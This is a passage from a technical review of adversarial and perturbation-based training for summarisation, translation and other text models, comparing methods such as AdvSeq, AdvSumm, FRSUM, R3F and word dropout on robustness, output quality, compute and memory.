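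*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested transfer more systematically, though on models that score text instead of generating it, such as search rankers. Stronger training on simple edits or gradient-guided swaps consistently helped against other kinds of swaps, including ones proposed by a language model. It did not reliably help against inserted content, and sometimes made models more vulnerable to it. Training with multi-step embedding perturbation had the same weakness. Training on paraphrases gave only weak gains in robustness.

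Typing errors are a particular problem for embedding perturbation. Cohen, Simai and Shaham (2026), in *Small Data, Big Noise*, argue that a small region around the original embeddings cannot cover edits that change how a word is tokenised. A misspelled word may split into three tokens instead of one, and shifting a single vector cannot add two positions. They therefore use the gradient to guide a search over character edits, and report substantial gains when only a small part of a pretrained model is fine-tuned. One of their plots shows misspelled sentences inside the regions around clean ones, but it reduces the embedding space to two dimensions, where distant points can look close.

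For pretrained translation models, plain random errors can work very well when the test contains the same errors. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, put one grammatical error into each sentence, for example a wrong article. They fine-tuned the encoders of four existing models on such text, without any gradient-based search. They also fine-tuned copies on the clean sentences, a control that separates level from fall. The table shows how many COMET points each model lost to article errors in English–Spanish translation:

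| Model | As published | Fine-tuned on clean text | Fine-tuned on text with article errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT (one language pair, trained from scratch) | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| M2M100 (100 languages) | 1.15 | 0.99 | 0.03 |
| mBART (50 languages, pretrained like BART) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.04 |

Clean fine-tuning raised M2M100's score on clean sentences from 75.99 to 77.39, but most of the drop caused by input errors remained. Fine-tuning on sentences with errors gave a similar clean score, 77.57, and almost eliminated the drop. The drop was harder to remove for wrong prepositions, which still lowered M2M100's score by 0.28 points after training on such errors, down from 1.36.

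Robustness to a third error type, swapped singular and plural nouns, is useful but could also cause mistakes. OPUS-MT's loss fell from 0.97 to 0.17 after it trained on sentences where the noun's number was wrong but the translation kept the original number. Other words in a sentence often reveal the right number, and scores on clean inputs did not fall. But where the noun is the only clue, as with "aeroplane" and "aeroplanes", a model trained this way could get the number wrong.

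Issam and colleagues also found that the encoder first detects the wrong word and then moves its vector towards that of the correct form. Fine-tuned models rely more on the attention heads that do this. Fine-tuning only the encoder made a model about as robust as fine-tuning all of it, while fine-tuning only the decoder did not. If gradient-based training works the same way, perturbing the decoder's input should add little protection against errors in the source.

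Some pretrained models handle typos fairly well without any such training. *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) tested models in six languages with real typos from Wikipedia's edit history. Versions of mT5, a multilingual T5, were the most robust, probably because of their huge training data. This fits Peters and Martins' finding that recent translation systems are far more robust to typos than older ones. For a known type of error, though, targeted training can matter more than the choice of model. Before fine-tuning, each of the four models lost at least 0.66 points to each of the three error types, but OPUS-MT lost 0.06 points to article errors after fine-tuning on them.

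## What training does to quality on unchanged inputs

Most inputs in everyday use are not attacks, so it matters whether adversarial training makes ordinary output better or worse. In the main experiments on pretrained summarisers, AdvSeq improved most of BART's scores on unaltered inputs, while AdvSumm, a 2025 method intended to make summaries less biased, lowered them.

### AdvSeq compared with standard fine-tuning

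Wu and colleagues fine-tuned BART on four datasets, both in the standard way and with AdvSeq, and scored the results on unaltered test sets:

| Dataset | Score | Standard BART | AdvSeq |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | ROUGE-L | 36.88 | 37.69 |
| | QuestEval | 45.89 | 47.61 |
| | FactCC | 23.64 | 24.67 |
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-L | 40.79 | 41.79 |
| | QuestEval | 51.15 | 51.50 |
| | FactCC | 76.09 | 72.43 |
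| WIKIPERSON | PARENT | 56.40 | 57.33 |
| | BLEU | 31.30 | 30.37 |
| Dialogue NLI | Hit@1 | 36.5 | 38.7 |

Seven of the nine scores improve, but the gains in ROUGE-L are at most one point. SSTIA, which mixes decoder inputs without gradient-based search, achieves about three quarters of AdvSeq's ROUGE-L gain on both news datasets. On CNN/DailyMail, AdvGrad alone lowers QuestEval to 50.67, although Wu and colleagues write that both halves of AdvSeq improve this score on both datasets.

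AdvSeq's biographies from WIKIPERSON tables match the references less closely than standard BART's, but the tables support more of their content. That support matters more than matching the references, because some references contain unsupported claims. For the unaltered table about the musician Adam Darski, AdvSeq left out the relatives that standard BART had invented, but added that his band formed in Gdynia in the early 1990s, which is not in the table either.

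In dialogue, AdvSeq made replies consistent with the conversation more probable, lowering their perplexity from 22.2 to 21.0. The perplexity of contradictory replies barely changed, from 16.1 to 15.9. Wu and colleagues explain that AdvSeq trains only on factually consistent samples, so it does not learn to reject contradictions. SSTIA made contradictory replies less probable and reached a higher Hit@1 of 40.9.

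### When faithfulness scores disagree

On CNN/DailyMail, AdvSeq's summaries score slightly higher for faithfulness on QuestEval and clearly lower on FactCC. Wu and colleagues trust QuestEval more, citing an experiment by Cao and Wang in *CLIFF* (2021). Two annotators marked the errors in 600 summaries from fine-tuned BART and PEGASUS, and Cao and Wang correlated the share of erroneous words with each automatic score, so a perfect score would have a correlation of −1.

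| Score | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| FactCC | −0.02 | −0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.13 | −0.06 |

QuestEval is the best of the three, but its correlation of −0.33 means it accounts for only about 11% of the variation in errors between summaries.

*QuestEval* (2021) scores a summary on its coverage of the article as well as its faithfulness, using two kinds of question. Questions generated from the summary test whether the article gives the same answers, and questions generated from the article test whether the summary contains the answers. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two results. A model that gets 0.60 on the first and 0.40 on the second scores 0.48. A new model that gets 0.57 and 0.44 scores 0.50, even though the article supports less of what the new model writes. AdvSeq's summaries could therefore cover more of the article while containing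 more errors.

A fall in FactCC is ambiguous too, because copying from the source raises the score. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues found this pattern among summarisers trained on Gigaword in *Faithful or Extractive?* (2021). They also fine-tuned a separate BART model on each of four groups of Gigaword examples, sorted by how many of the summary's words came from the source. The model trained on the least copied group took 50% of its words from the source, and human judges rated 72% of its summaries faithful. For the model trained on the most copied group, the figures were 87% and 89%. A summariser can therefore become more faithful by rewording less, without understanding the article any better.

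AdvSeq may have lost FactCC points by copying less. Among the ten systems that Wu and colleagues tested on CNN/DailyMail, the four with the highest ROUGE-L have the four lowest FactCC scores, which would fit this explanation. But rewording also creates more opportunities for real errors, so the drop could still reflect less accurate summaries.

FactCC still has some value. Cao and Wang tested a system that generates several candidate summaries and picks the one with the highest FactCC score. In their human comparison on XSum, judges found its summaries more factual than standard BART's in 23.7% of cases and less factual in 4.7%. They also write that the system sometimes chose summaries with peculiar words and no better factuality.

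FactCC scores also vary between experiments. Standard fine-tuned BART scores 76.09 on CNN/DailyMail in the AdvSeq experiments but 49.07 in Cao and Wang's, although its ROUGE-L is almost the same in both.

ROUGE cannot settle the question either. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) estimates that ROUGE's correlation with human judgement is close to zero when systems differ by the small amounts common in practice. An earlier study cited by Ladhak and colleagues found hallucinations in almost 77% of XSum's reference summaries, so a higher ROUGE on XSum can even reflect errors. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes many studies that found weak or inconsistent correlations between human ratings and automatic scores more broadly.

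### What human judges preferred

Wu and colleagues asked two trained annotators to compare outputs from AdvSeq and standard BART on 100 samples each from XSum and WIKIPERSON. The figures are percentages of their judgements:

| Dataset | Quality | AdvSeq better | Tied | BART better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | Faithfulness | 27.0 | 53.5 | 19.5 |
| | Informativeness | 33.5 | 43.5 | 23.0 |
| WIKIPERSON | Faithfulness | 40.0 | 41.0 | 19.0 |
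| | Informativeness | 31.5 | 52.5 | 16.0 |

The faithfulness result on XSum could easily be due to chance. Of 200 judgements, 54 favoured AdvSeq and 39 favoured BART. If neither were better, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in seven. The two annotators also rated the same samples, so their judgements provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would.

The result on WIKIPERSON is much stronger. AdvSeq won 80 judgements to 38, and a split that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time even with half as many judgements. The human judgements, like the PARENT scores, therefore indicate that AdvSeq improved these biographies.

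PARENT scores can still be misleading. Aug-plan, another method in the comparison, scored slightly higher on PARENT than standard BART (56.75 against 56.40), but the annotators judged its biographies less faithful in 67.5% of cases and more faithful in only 10.5%. Its BLEU score was far below BART's (17.12 against 31.30), which did reflect the lower faithfulness.

Human judgements would be most useful for CNN/DailyMail, where the automatic scores conflict, but Wu and colleagues left it out of this comparison. It is unclear whether AdvSeq makes the CNN/DailyMail summaries more or less faithful.

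### How AdvSumm perturbs the encoder's output

In *AdvSumm*, Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues at Columbia University use adversarial training to reduce bias in summaries. For example, a model may wrongly call a footballer Indian because the name in the input was changed to "Ram Gupta". They reason that a model less sensitive to small input changes should make fewer such mistakes.

For each article $x$ with reference summary $y$, they train as follows:

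1. Run the encoder to get its output $e_x$, the vectors that the decoder uses.
2. Run the decoder and compute the likelihood loss on the reference.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to $e_x$, and move every number in $e_x$ by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss:

$$e'_x = e_x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_x}\right)$$

4. Run the decoder on $e'_x$, compute the likelihood loss again, and update both the encoder and the decoder.

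The weight update uses only the loss from the perturbed vectors. The clean example serves to find the perturbation and contributes nothing else.

The sign function makes a number with a tiny gradient move as far as one with a large gradient. If the gradient is (3, −0.02) and $\epsilon$ is 0.01, the step is (0.01, −0.01). The paper's printed algorithm caps each entry of the gradient at $\epsilon$ instead of taking its sign.

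Gupta and colleagues tested two pretrained models, BART-large and the base version of Flan-T5, which is a T5 with further training to follow instructions. They set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 and used two tests of bias:

- **Nationality.** They fine-tuned the models on XSum and tested them on 71,763 articles in which other researchers had replaced people's names with names typical of another country. The score is the percentage of articles for which the summary gives a nationality that contradicts the article.
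- **Political framing.** They fine-tuned the models to turn left-wing, right-wing and centrist reports of the same event into one neutral summary. A word list gives each emotional word an arousal value, and the score adds up the values in the summary. The test set has 307 examples.

Lower is better for both bias scores. The ROUGE-1 scores come from the XSum test set for the nationality experiment and from the framing test set for the other.

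| Test | Model | Bias, standard | Bias, AdvSumm | ROUGE-1, standard | ROUGE-1, AdvSumm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nationality errors (%) | BART | 5.61 | 1.76 | 43.45 | 40.02 |
| | Flan-T5 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 39.99 | 37.86 |
| Arousal | BART | 2.09 | 0.92 | 45.94 | 43.01 |
| | Flan-T5 | 3.26 | 0.84 | 44.81 | 41.07 |

AdvSumm removed more than two thirds of BART's nationality errors, with the rate for names associated with Asian countries falling from 13.41% to 4.42%. Flan-T5 already made few such errors, and AdvSumm reduced its rate by only 0.04 percentage points, about 29 articles, while lowering ROUGE-1 by 2.13 points. Replacing BART with standard Flan-T5 would have been more effective than applying AdvSumm to BART, because the two have nearly the same ROUGE-1 (39.99 and 40.02) but Flan-T5 makes less than half as many nationality errors.

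Gupta and colleagues also tested back-translation, which adds paraphrases of the training articles made by translating them into German and back. It lowered BART's nationality errors to 3.96% and its ROUGE-1 to 41.91. AdvSumm removed more errors and lost more ROUGE-1, but both methods removed about 1.1 percentage points of errors for each point of ROUGE-1 lost. On framing, AdvSumm did much better than back-translation, which raised ROUGE-1 to 46.51 but also slightly raised arousal, to 2.17.

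Both bias scores can improve for reasons other than reduced bias. A summary avoids giving a wrong nationality if it mentions none. Arousal is a sum over words, so a shorter or less informative summary tends to score lower. Arousal also does not measure factual accuracy. In one AdvSumm summary, a gunman at a Texas church killed two people and wounded three others, but the source mentions no wounded.

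### Attack strength and the claim about quality

Gupta and colleagues describe $\epsilon$ as a knob that trades summary quality for less bias. They varied it for Flan-T5 on the framing test:

| $\epsilon$ | ROUGE-1 | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.81 | 3.26 |
| 0.001 | 44.38 | 2.75 |
| 0.01 | 41.07 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 14.52 | 0.45 |

The last row has the lowest arousal, but its ROUGE-1 of 14.52 means the summaries have little in common with the references. The bias score does not show that the model is useless for summarization.

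Whether 0.01 is a "sweet spot", as Gupta and colleagues call it in the *AdvSumm* preprint, depends on how much quality one is willing to lose. Compared with 0, a setting of 0.001 lowers ROUGE-1 by 1% and arousal by 16%, while 0.01 lowers ROUGE-1 by 8% and arousal by 74%. The preprint reports no results for settings between 0.001 and 0.01, where a better compromise might lie. The row for 0.01 is also identical to the final test result, so Gupta and colleagues may have used the test data to choose the setting.

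AdvSumm lowered ROUGE-1, the paper's only measure of quality, in all four comparisons, by 2.13 to 3.74 points. For comparison, AdvSeq raised ROUGE-1 on XSum by 0.86 points. The drop contradicts the abstract, which says AdvSumm reduces bias "without compromising summarization quality". Gupta and colleagues acknowledge the lower scores in their results section and call the trade-off expected.

The claim could still hold on XSum, since a model may lose overlap with flawed references because it invents less, but no human ratings are reported that would confirm this. This explanation is weaker for the framing test, where the references are neutral summaries. Removing slanted language should have raised the overlap there, but it fell by about three points for BART and nearly four for Flan-T5.

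### Whether robustness has to cost quality

There is some theoretical reason to expect adversarial training to lower quality on unchanged inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that a simple classification problem has a trade-off between robustness to adversarial perturbations and ordinary accuracy. They argue that robust classifiers learn different features from standard ones. Guessing a nationality from a name may be something that standard models learn and robust ones don't. A model that stops guessing makes fewer errors on articles with swapped names, but it may match fewer of XSum's references because the guess is often right in ordinary news.

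Limited training data can also lower accuracy on clean inputs. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) studied linear regression in a setting where one model is perfect on both clean and perturbed inputs. Training on extra perturbed examples could still raise the error on clean inputs, even when every extra example had the correct answer. They prove that robust self-training avoids this in the linear case, and in their experiments on small photographs it improved accuracy on both clean and perturbed inputs.

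Results on language are often more favourable. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) found in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models* that perturbing embeddings significantly improved performance on ordinary data, while perturbing the text itself improved robustness more. AdvSeq's two halves fit this pattern on XSum, where AdvGrad reached a ROUGE-L of 37.81 and AdvSwap 37.21, but their scores were equal on CNN/DailyMail. Adversarial training also often improved text scoring models' performance on clean data in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*.

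Model size may matter too. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness* (2026), adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of ELECTRA-small, a small pretrained encoder, from 78.16% to 62.85%. The larger ELECTRA-base gained 4.51 points on clean questions and 19.53 on adversarial ones when trained on 80% clean and 20% adversarial data. But size cannot explain why AdvSeq and AdvSumm had opposite effects, because both used BART-large.

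### Why AdvSeq gained and AdvSumm lost

The two methods differ in perturbation size, the layer they perturb, and whether the loss includes the clean example. No study has gone from one method to the other by changing these one at a time, so any explanation is an inference.

A third method, *FRSUM* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022), from largely the same group as AdvSeq, helps narrow this down. It perturbs the encoder's output as AdvSumm does, but keeps the likelihood loss on the clean example. For a name or number in the reference, it collects other names or numbers from the article as alternatives. It then shifts the encoder's output in the direction that makes the correct one less probable, and penalises the model unless it still scores the correct one above every alternative by a set margin.

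The table compares the methods on a 400-token article, using BART. The length for AdvSumm follows from its formula, which changes each of the 409,600 numbers by 0.01, giving 0.01 × √409,600 = 6.4.

| | AdvSeq (AdvGrad part) | FRSUM | AdvSumm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbed vectors | Encoder and decoder embeddings | Encoder output | Encoder output |
| Total length of perturbation | At most 0.2 | At most 0.5 | 6.4 |
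| Clean likelihood in the loss | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change in ROUGE-1 on XSum | +0.93 | −0.45 | −3.43 |

The choice of layer to perturb probably affects quality least. FRSUM perturbs the same vectors as AdvSumm, but it changed ROUGE-L by less than half a point in every test of BART and T5. It also reduced the average number of factual errors that annotators counted in 100 of T5's CNN/DailyMail summaries from 30 to 17.5.

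The size of the perturbation is the best-supported explanation, because AdvSumm's experiment varies only $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 0.001$, the perturbation of a 512-token input to Flan-T5 has a length of about 0.6, close to FRSUM's limit, and ROUGE-1 falls by only 0.43 points. The comparison between methods is less exact because embeddings and encoder outputs may differ in scale, so a step of 0.5 could be large for one and small for the other. The steep fall in ROUGE-1 as $\epsilon$ increases suggests that the code uses the sign formula, because raising a cap on gradients that are already small would change little.

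Leaving out the clean example is not enough by itself to cause a large loss in quality, because AdvSumm also leaves it out at a perturbation size of 0.001, where there is no such loss. With larger perturbations, leaving it out probably makes the damage worse, because the decoder trains only on shifted vectors but receives unshifted ones at test time. AdvSumm also computes its perturbation from the reference, so label leaking may add to the problem.

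AdvSeq's gain seems to have a different cause, since almost all of AdvGrad's improvement on XSum disappeared without the KL term. A small perturbation and a clean likelihood loss may be enough to keep quality on unchanged inputs from falling, while the consistency loss may be what improves it. Adding a clean likelihood loss to AdvSumm at $\epsilon = 0.01$ would test the first part, and replacing its likelihood loss on perturbed vectors with a consistency loss would test the second.

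## Time and memory compared with standard fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues report that one AdvSeq training step on BART takes about four times as long as a standard fine-tuning step and uses about 1.7 times as much GPU memory. They count three extra forward passes and one extra backward pass, but do not explain how these add up to a fourfold increase in time.

### Where the extra time goes

A backward pass takes longer than a forward pass because it computes two sets of gradients, one for the vectors inside the network and one for the weights. Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020), in *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, therefore count it as two forward passes, which makes a standard step equivalent to three forward passes.

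Each of AdvSeq's two backward passes covers two forward passes. One goes back through the clean and noisy examples, and the other through the AdvGrad and AdvSwap samples. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of compute and going back through it takes two, so that standard fine-tuning takes three units per step. If gradients flow through all four of AdvSeq's forward passes, the total is 12 units, or four times the standard amount, which matches the reported figure. Counting each backward pass as if it covered only one forward pass would give 4 + 2 × 2 = 8 units, or 2.7 times the standard amount.

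Choosing the replacement words probably adds little computation. AdvSwap compares each selected token's embedding with those of other tokens, and BART's output layer already does a similar calculation over the whole vocabulary for every token of the summary.

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a backward pass takes only as much compute as a forward pass if it skips the weight gradients. A second AdvGrad search step would then add two units and bring AdvSeq to about 4.7 times the standard time. FreeLB reuses weight gradients from the search, which by the same estimate adds one unit per search step but requires no extra pass.

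### Where the extra memory goes

The memory that training uses for the weights, their gradients and the optimizer's running averages does not depend on the batch. Most of the rest holds activations, the intermediate vectors that a forward pass stores until the backward pass has used them. AdvSeq stores two sets of activations at once because each of its backward passes covers two computations.

If $F$ is the fixed share of standard memory use and $A$ the share taken by activations, then

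$$F + A = 1, \qquad F + 2A = 1.7$$

which gives $A = 0.7$ and $F = 0.3$. Activations would therefore fill about 70% of the memory in standard fine-tuning. This is an inference from the reported total, and it would change with the batch size and the length of the articles.

Storing all four computations at once would take 0.3 + 4 × 0.7 = 3.1 times the standard memory. AdvSeq avoids this because it must backpropagate through the clean and noisy examples before building the other two samples, and it can then discard the activations from the first two. Even so, on a GPU that standard fine-tuning already fills, AdvSeq would have to halve the batch. Summing the gradients from two half-batches before each update would restore the original batch size.

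Gradient checkpointing also saves memory, by discarding most activations during the forward pass and recomputing them during the backward pass. *Chronicals* (2026), a paper on faster fine-tuning of language models, reports that it reduces activation memory by a factor of two to three and adds about 20% more computation. With those figures, AdvSeq would need 0.8 to 1.0 times the memory of standard fine-tuning without checkpointing, but its training time would rise from 4 to about 4.8 times that of standard fine-tuning.

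Checkpointing reduces total memory proportionally less than it reduces activation memory. In *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), it cut the memory for fine-tuning LLaMA-3-8B, a decoder-only model, by about a third, from 292.8 to 193.1 GB across eight GPUs. The texts were up to 8,192 tokens long.

### Passes needed by other methods

*ARCH* (Zuo, Liang and colleagues, 2021) compares the number of passes that several methods need per update. $S$ is the number of search steps, and $T_c$ is the number of epochs (complete passes through the training data) for which the paper's own method, ARCH, keeps each perturbation. The counts in the AdvSeq row come from Wu and colleagues.

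| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 1 |
| R3F | 2 | 1 |
| FreeLB | $1 + S$ | $1 + S$ |
| SMART | $1 + S$ | $1 + S$ |
| ARCH | $2 + (S-1)/T_c$ | $1 + S/T_c$ |
| AdvSeq | 4 | 2 |

With three search steps, FreeLB and SMART need four forward and four backward passes, so they take about four times as long as standard training. With a single step, they take about twice as long.

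The compute estimate for R3F needs the same correction as the one for AdvSeq. Aghajanyan and colleagues put it at four units, or 1.3 times that of standard fine-tuning. But R3F's loss compares a clean prediction with a noisy one, and if gradients flow through both, R3F takes six units, twice as many as standard fine-tuning.

### Reusing old perturbations

ARCH saves time by searching for new perturbations only occasionally. For example, it might search once every 20 epochs and reuse the result in between. With three search steps, that averages 2.1 forward and 1.15 backward passes per update. When ARCH does search, it mixes the new perturbation $\Delta$ with the old one:

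$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \alpha\,\delta_{\text{old}} + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta$$

Training a large Transformer translation model from scratch on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs took 176 GPU hours with ARCH and 576 with SMART. Both models scored 29.8 BLEU, compared with 29.1 for standard training. When Zuo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews, ARCH took about half as long as SMART.

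Storing the perturbations takes a lot of memory, because each token needs its own vector. Zuo and colleagues estimate about 100 GB for the English–German data, but this seems low. If an average pair has 50 tokens and each token needs 1,024 two-byte numbers, the total is about 460 GB.

Their solution is to store perturbations for only a small share of the sentences. To build one for any other sentence, ARCH does the following:

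1. Represent each sentence by the average of its word embeddings, and find the stored sentences most similar to the new one. This happens once, before training.
2. Average each neighbour's perturbation over its words, which leaves one vector per neighbour.
3. Average those vectors and add the result to every word of the new sentence.

On a German–English dataset, translation quality stayed about the same when ARCH stored perturbations for only 1% of the sentences, about 1,400. Choosing neighbours at random lowered the score and made it vary more between runs, so the stored vectors seem to carry some information about similar sentences.

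These perturbations are no longer close to a worst case, because they may come from a model that is many epochs out of date and they shift every word of a sentence in the same direction. Zuo and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks may be weak and say their aim is better output on clean inputs. ARCH still averaged 0.4 BLEU points more than SMART across six translation directions on small datasets. The researchers attribute this to more stable gradients, because the model trains on the same perturbed examples several times.

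ARCH would be less useful for most fine-tuning of BART. Summarisation runs usually last only a few epochs, so there are few chances to reuse a perturbation.

### What AdvGen's 20% includes

Cheng and colleagues report a much smaller cost for AdvGen, with translation models trained from scratch. They write that "this function" adds at most 20% to the time of a standard Transformer. The function builds the altered sentences, but training on them takes further passes:

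- The gradient for the source swaps can come from the ordinary clean pass, at little extra cost.
- The gradient for the decoder swaps needs another forward pass, on the altered source, and a backward pass to the decoder's embeddings. The forward pass alone costs about a third of a standard step.
- Training on the finished pair needs a full forward and backward pass, which costs as much as a standard step.
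- AdvGen also trains two bidirectional language models, each made of two six-layer Transformers.

The whole procedure should therefore take more than twice as long as standard training. The 20% may cover only the time spent choosing positions and replacement words. Takase and Kiyono also expect AdvGen to take longer than embedding perturbation because of its language models, but they did not time it.

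### Random noise in place of a search

A gradient-based search is worth its extra compute only if it gives better results than perturbations that need no gradient. R3F uses the same kind of consistency loss as SMART, but draws the perturbation from a normal or uniform distribution instead of searching for it.

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained BART with R3F on three summarisation datasets. ROUGE-1 rose from 44.16 to 44.38 on CNN/DailyMail, from 39.29 to 40.45 on Gigaword and from 24.19 to 30.31 on a set of long Reddit posts. The Reddit gain may partly reflect a weak baseline, since standard BART scored 2.4 points below PEGASUS there but about the same on the other two datasets.

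Wu and colleagues' experiments allow a comparison with gradient-based training on the same model. The R3F and AdvGrad times below are estimates based on the number of computations, and the AdvSeq time is as reported.

| Training of pretrained BART | Time per step | XSum, ROUGE-L | CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-L | WIKIPERSON, PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1 | 36.88 | 40.79 | 56.40 |
| R3F | 1.3 to 2 | 37.24 | 41.00 | 56.56 |
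| AdvGrad | about 3 | 37.81 | 41.36 | 56.81 |
| AdvSeq | about 4 | 37.69 | 41.79 | 57.33 |

Using gradients to choose perturbations improves results. R3F, which doesn't do this, achieves 44% of AdvSeq's gain on XSum but only 21% on CNN/DailyMail and 17% on WIKIPERSON. The word swaps, which account for the increase from three to four, help on CNN/DailyMail and WIKIPERSON but not on XSum.

It is harder to judge whether the gains justify the time, because Wu and colleagues gave each method the same training settings rather than the same computing budget. In the time one AdvSeq run takes, a user could fine-tune with R3F two or three times and keep the model that does best on validation data. Nobody has reported a comparison of these two options for BART.

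In translation, R3F scores closer to gradient-based methods. Zuo and colleagues trained models from scratch in six directions on small datasets, with three runs for each result. Standard training averaged 33.3 BLEU, FreeLB 33.9, R3F 34.0 and SMART 34.2. R3F, which uses random noise, achieved about 85% of SMART's improvement in roughly 30% of the time. Results were also close for fine-tuned BERT, which averaged 83.7 on GLUE with R3F and 83.8 with SMART.

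Noise also did about as well as a search on one test of robustness. On Adversarial NLI, a set of questions that people wrote to mislead language models, BERT scored 48.4 with standard fine-tuning, 48.8 with R3F (noise) and 48.9 with SMART (search), so neither method helped much.

### Word dropout and random replacement

Takase and Kiyono tested even simpler perturbations. Word dropout replaces the embeddings of randomly chosen tokens with zeros (about 10% of tokens in the main experiments), and random replacement swaps up to the same share of tokens for random ones. Both methods train the model only on the altered sentence, with the usual likelihood loss, so neither needs an extra pass through the model.

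The comparison of these methods with embedding perturbation used Transformers trained from scratch on 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs. Speed is the number of tokens processed per second, relative to standard training of the same model. BLEU scores are averages over seven unaltered test sets.

| Training | Smaller model, speed | Smaller model, BLEU | Larger model, speed | Larger model, BLEU |
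|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.00 | 26.59 | 1.00 | 26.88 |
| Word dropout | 1.00 | 26.67 | 1.00 | 27.52 |
| Random replacement | 0.99 | 26.61 | 1.00 | 27.57 |
| Similar-word replacement | 0.95 | 26.66 | 0.92 | 27.37 |
| Scheduled sampling | 0.88 | 26.54 | 0.87 | 26.99 |
| Embedding perturbation | 0.44 | 26.72 | 0.33 | 27.34 |

Embedding perturbation scores highest with the smaller model, but all six scores are within 0.2 points of each other. With the larger model, word dropout and random replacement score higher than embedding perturbation and take a third of the time. Similar-word replacement, which best protected translations from noisy inputs, needs only slightly more resources than standard training.

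Embedding perturbation needs two forward and two backward passes, so it should run at about half the speed of standard fine-tuning. The smaller model's speed is close to that, but the larger model runs at only a third of the standard speed. Takase and Kiyono do not explain why. The extra activations may leave less GPU memory free and force smaller batches.

At the cloud prices of the time, one run of the larger model with embedding perturbation cost an estimated 1,800 US dollars. Standard training, which was three times as fast, would have cost about 600 dollars. Most projects need several runs to choose their settings, so the total difference grows with each run.

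Embedding perturbation still scored below random replacement and word dropout when Takase and Kiyono added 20 million machine-translated sentence pairs and used an even larger model. Standard training reached 29.02 BLEU, embedding perturbation 29.43, random replacement 29.73 and word dropout 29.78.

### Comparisons with equal training time

Embedding perturbation did best on a small German–English dataset of 160,000 sentence pairs, as long as every method was trained for the same number of updates. Takase and Kiyono then gave the faster methods twice as many updates, which made the training times roughly equal. Each score is the average of three models trained from scratch.

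| Training | BLEU, same number of updates | BLEU, twice as many updates |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 35.22 | Not reported |
| Random replacement | 35.53 | 35.81 |
| Word dropout | 35.64 | 36.06 |
| Random replacement and word dropout | Not reported | 36.20 |
| Similar-word replacement and word dropout | Not reported | 36.22 |
| Embedding perturbation | 36.09 | Not reported |

Given the same training time, the best combination of low-compute methods scores 36.22 and embedding perturbation scores 36.09. The 0.13-point gap is too small to show that the low-compute methods are better, but embedding perturbation no longer has an advantage.

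The comparison does not include a standard model trained for twice as long, so some of the low-overhead methods' improvement could come from the extra updates. Similarly, doubling the batch size accounted for most of the gain from Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant's learned generator.

With random replacement or word dropout, the larger model reached standard training's final score on the English–German validation set sooner than it did with standard training. Embedding perturbation took at least twice as long as the other methods to reach comparable scores.

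### A test closer to fine-tuning

Results from training translation models from scratch may not apply well to fine-tuning, where the model starts from good weights and trains briefly. Takase and Kiyono's closest test to fine-tuning was on grammar correction. They trained a large Transformer on artificial sentence pairs without perturbation, then fine-tuned it on real corrections with each kind of perturbation.

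The scores below are $F_{0.5}$ on two test sets, BEA and CoNLL, averaged over five models. $F_{0.5}$ combines precision, the share of the model's corrections that are right, with recall, the share of errors that it corrects, and gives more weight to precision.

| Fine-tuning | BEA | CoNLL |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 64.74 | 61.62 |
| Random replacement | 64.67 | 62.22 |
| Word dropout | 65.47 | 62.22 |
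| Random replacement and word dropout | 65.94 | 62.33 |
| Similar-word replacement and word dropout | 65.97 | 62.29 |
| Scheduled sampling | 65.18 | 62.30 |
| Embedding perturbation | 65.90 | 62.23 |

Embedding perturbation improves on standard fine-tuning by 1.16 points on BEA and 0.61 on CoNLL. Combining replacement with word dropout does just as well with a fraction of the computation, and on these datasets it needs no extra updates to do so. Random replacement alone does not help on BEA.

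This still differs from fine-tuning BART. The first stage used the same task as the second, with artificial errors in the input, whereas BART learns a general repair task from unlabelled text. Wu and colleagues did not compare against word dropout or random replacement. These would be the most useful baselines to add, since they take almost no extra time or memory.

### Adapters save less than expected

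Much recent fine-tuning uses adapters, small sets of new weights trained while the pretrained weights stay fixed. The best-known method, LoRA, adds a pair of narrow matrices to selected layers. Adapters need far less memory for weight gradients and optimizer averages, but adversarial training still requires most of its extra time and memory.

Even with LoRA, perturbing the input requires passing the gradient back through the whole frozen network. He and colleagues estimate that a LoRA training step skips nearly all the weight gradients but keeps the rest of the computation. On that basis, each of AdvSeq's four computations would take two units of compute instead of three, for a total of eight. Standard LoRA fine-tuning would take two, so AdvSeq would still take four times as long.

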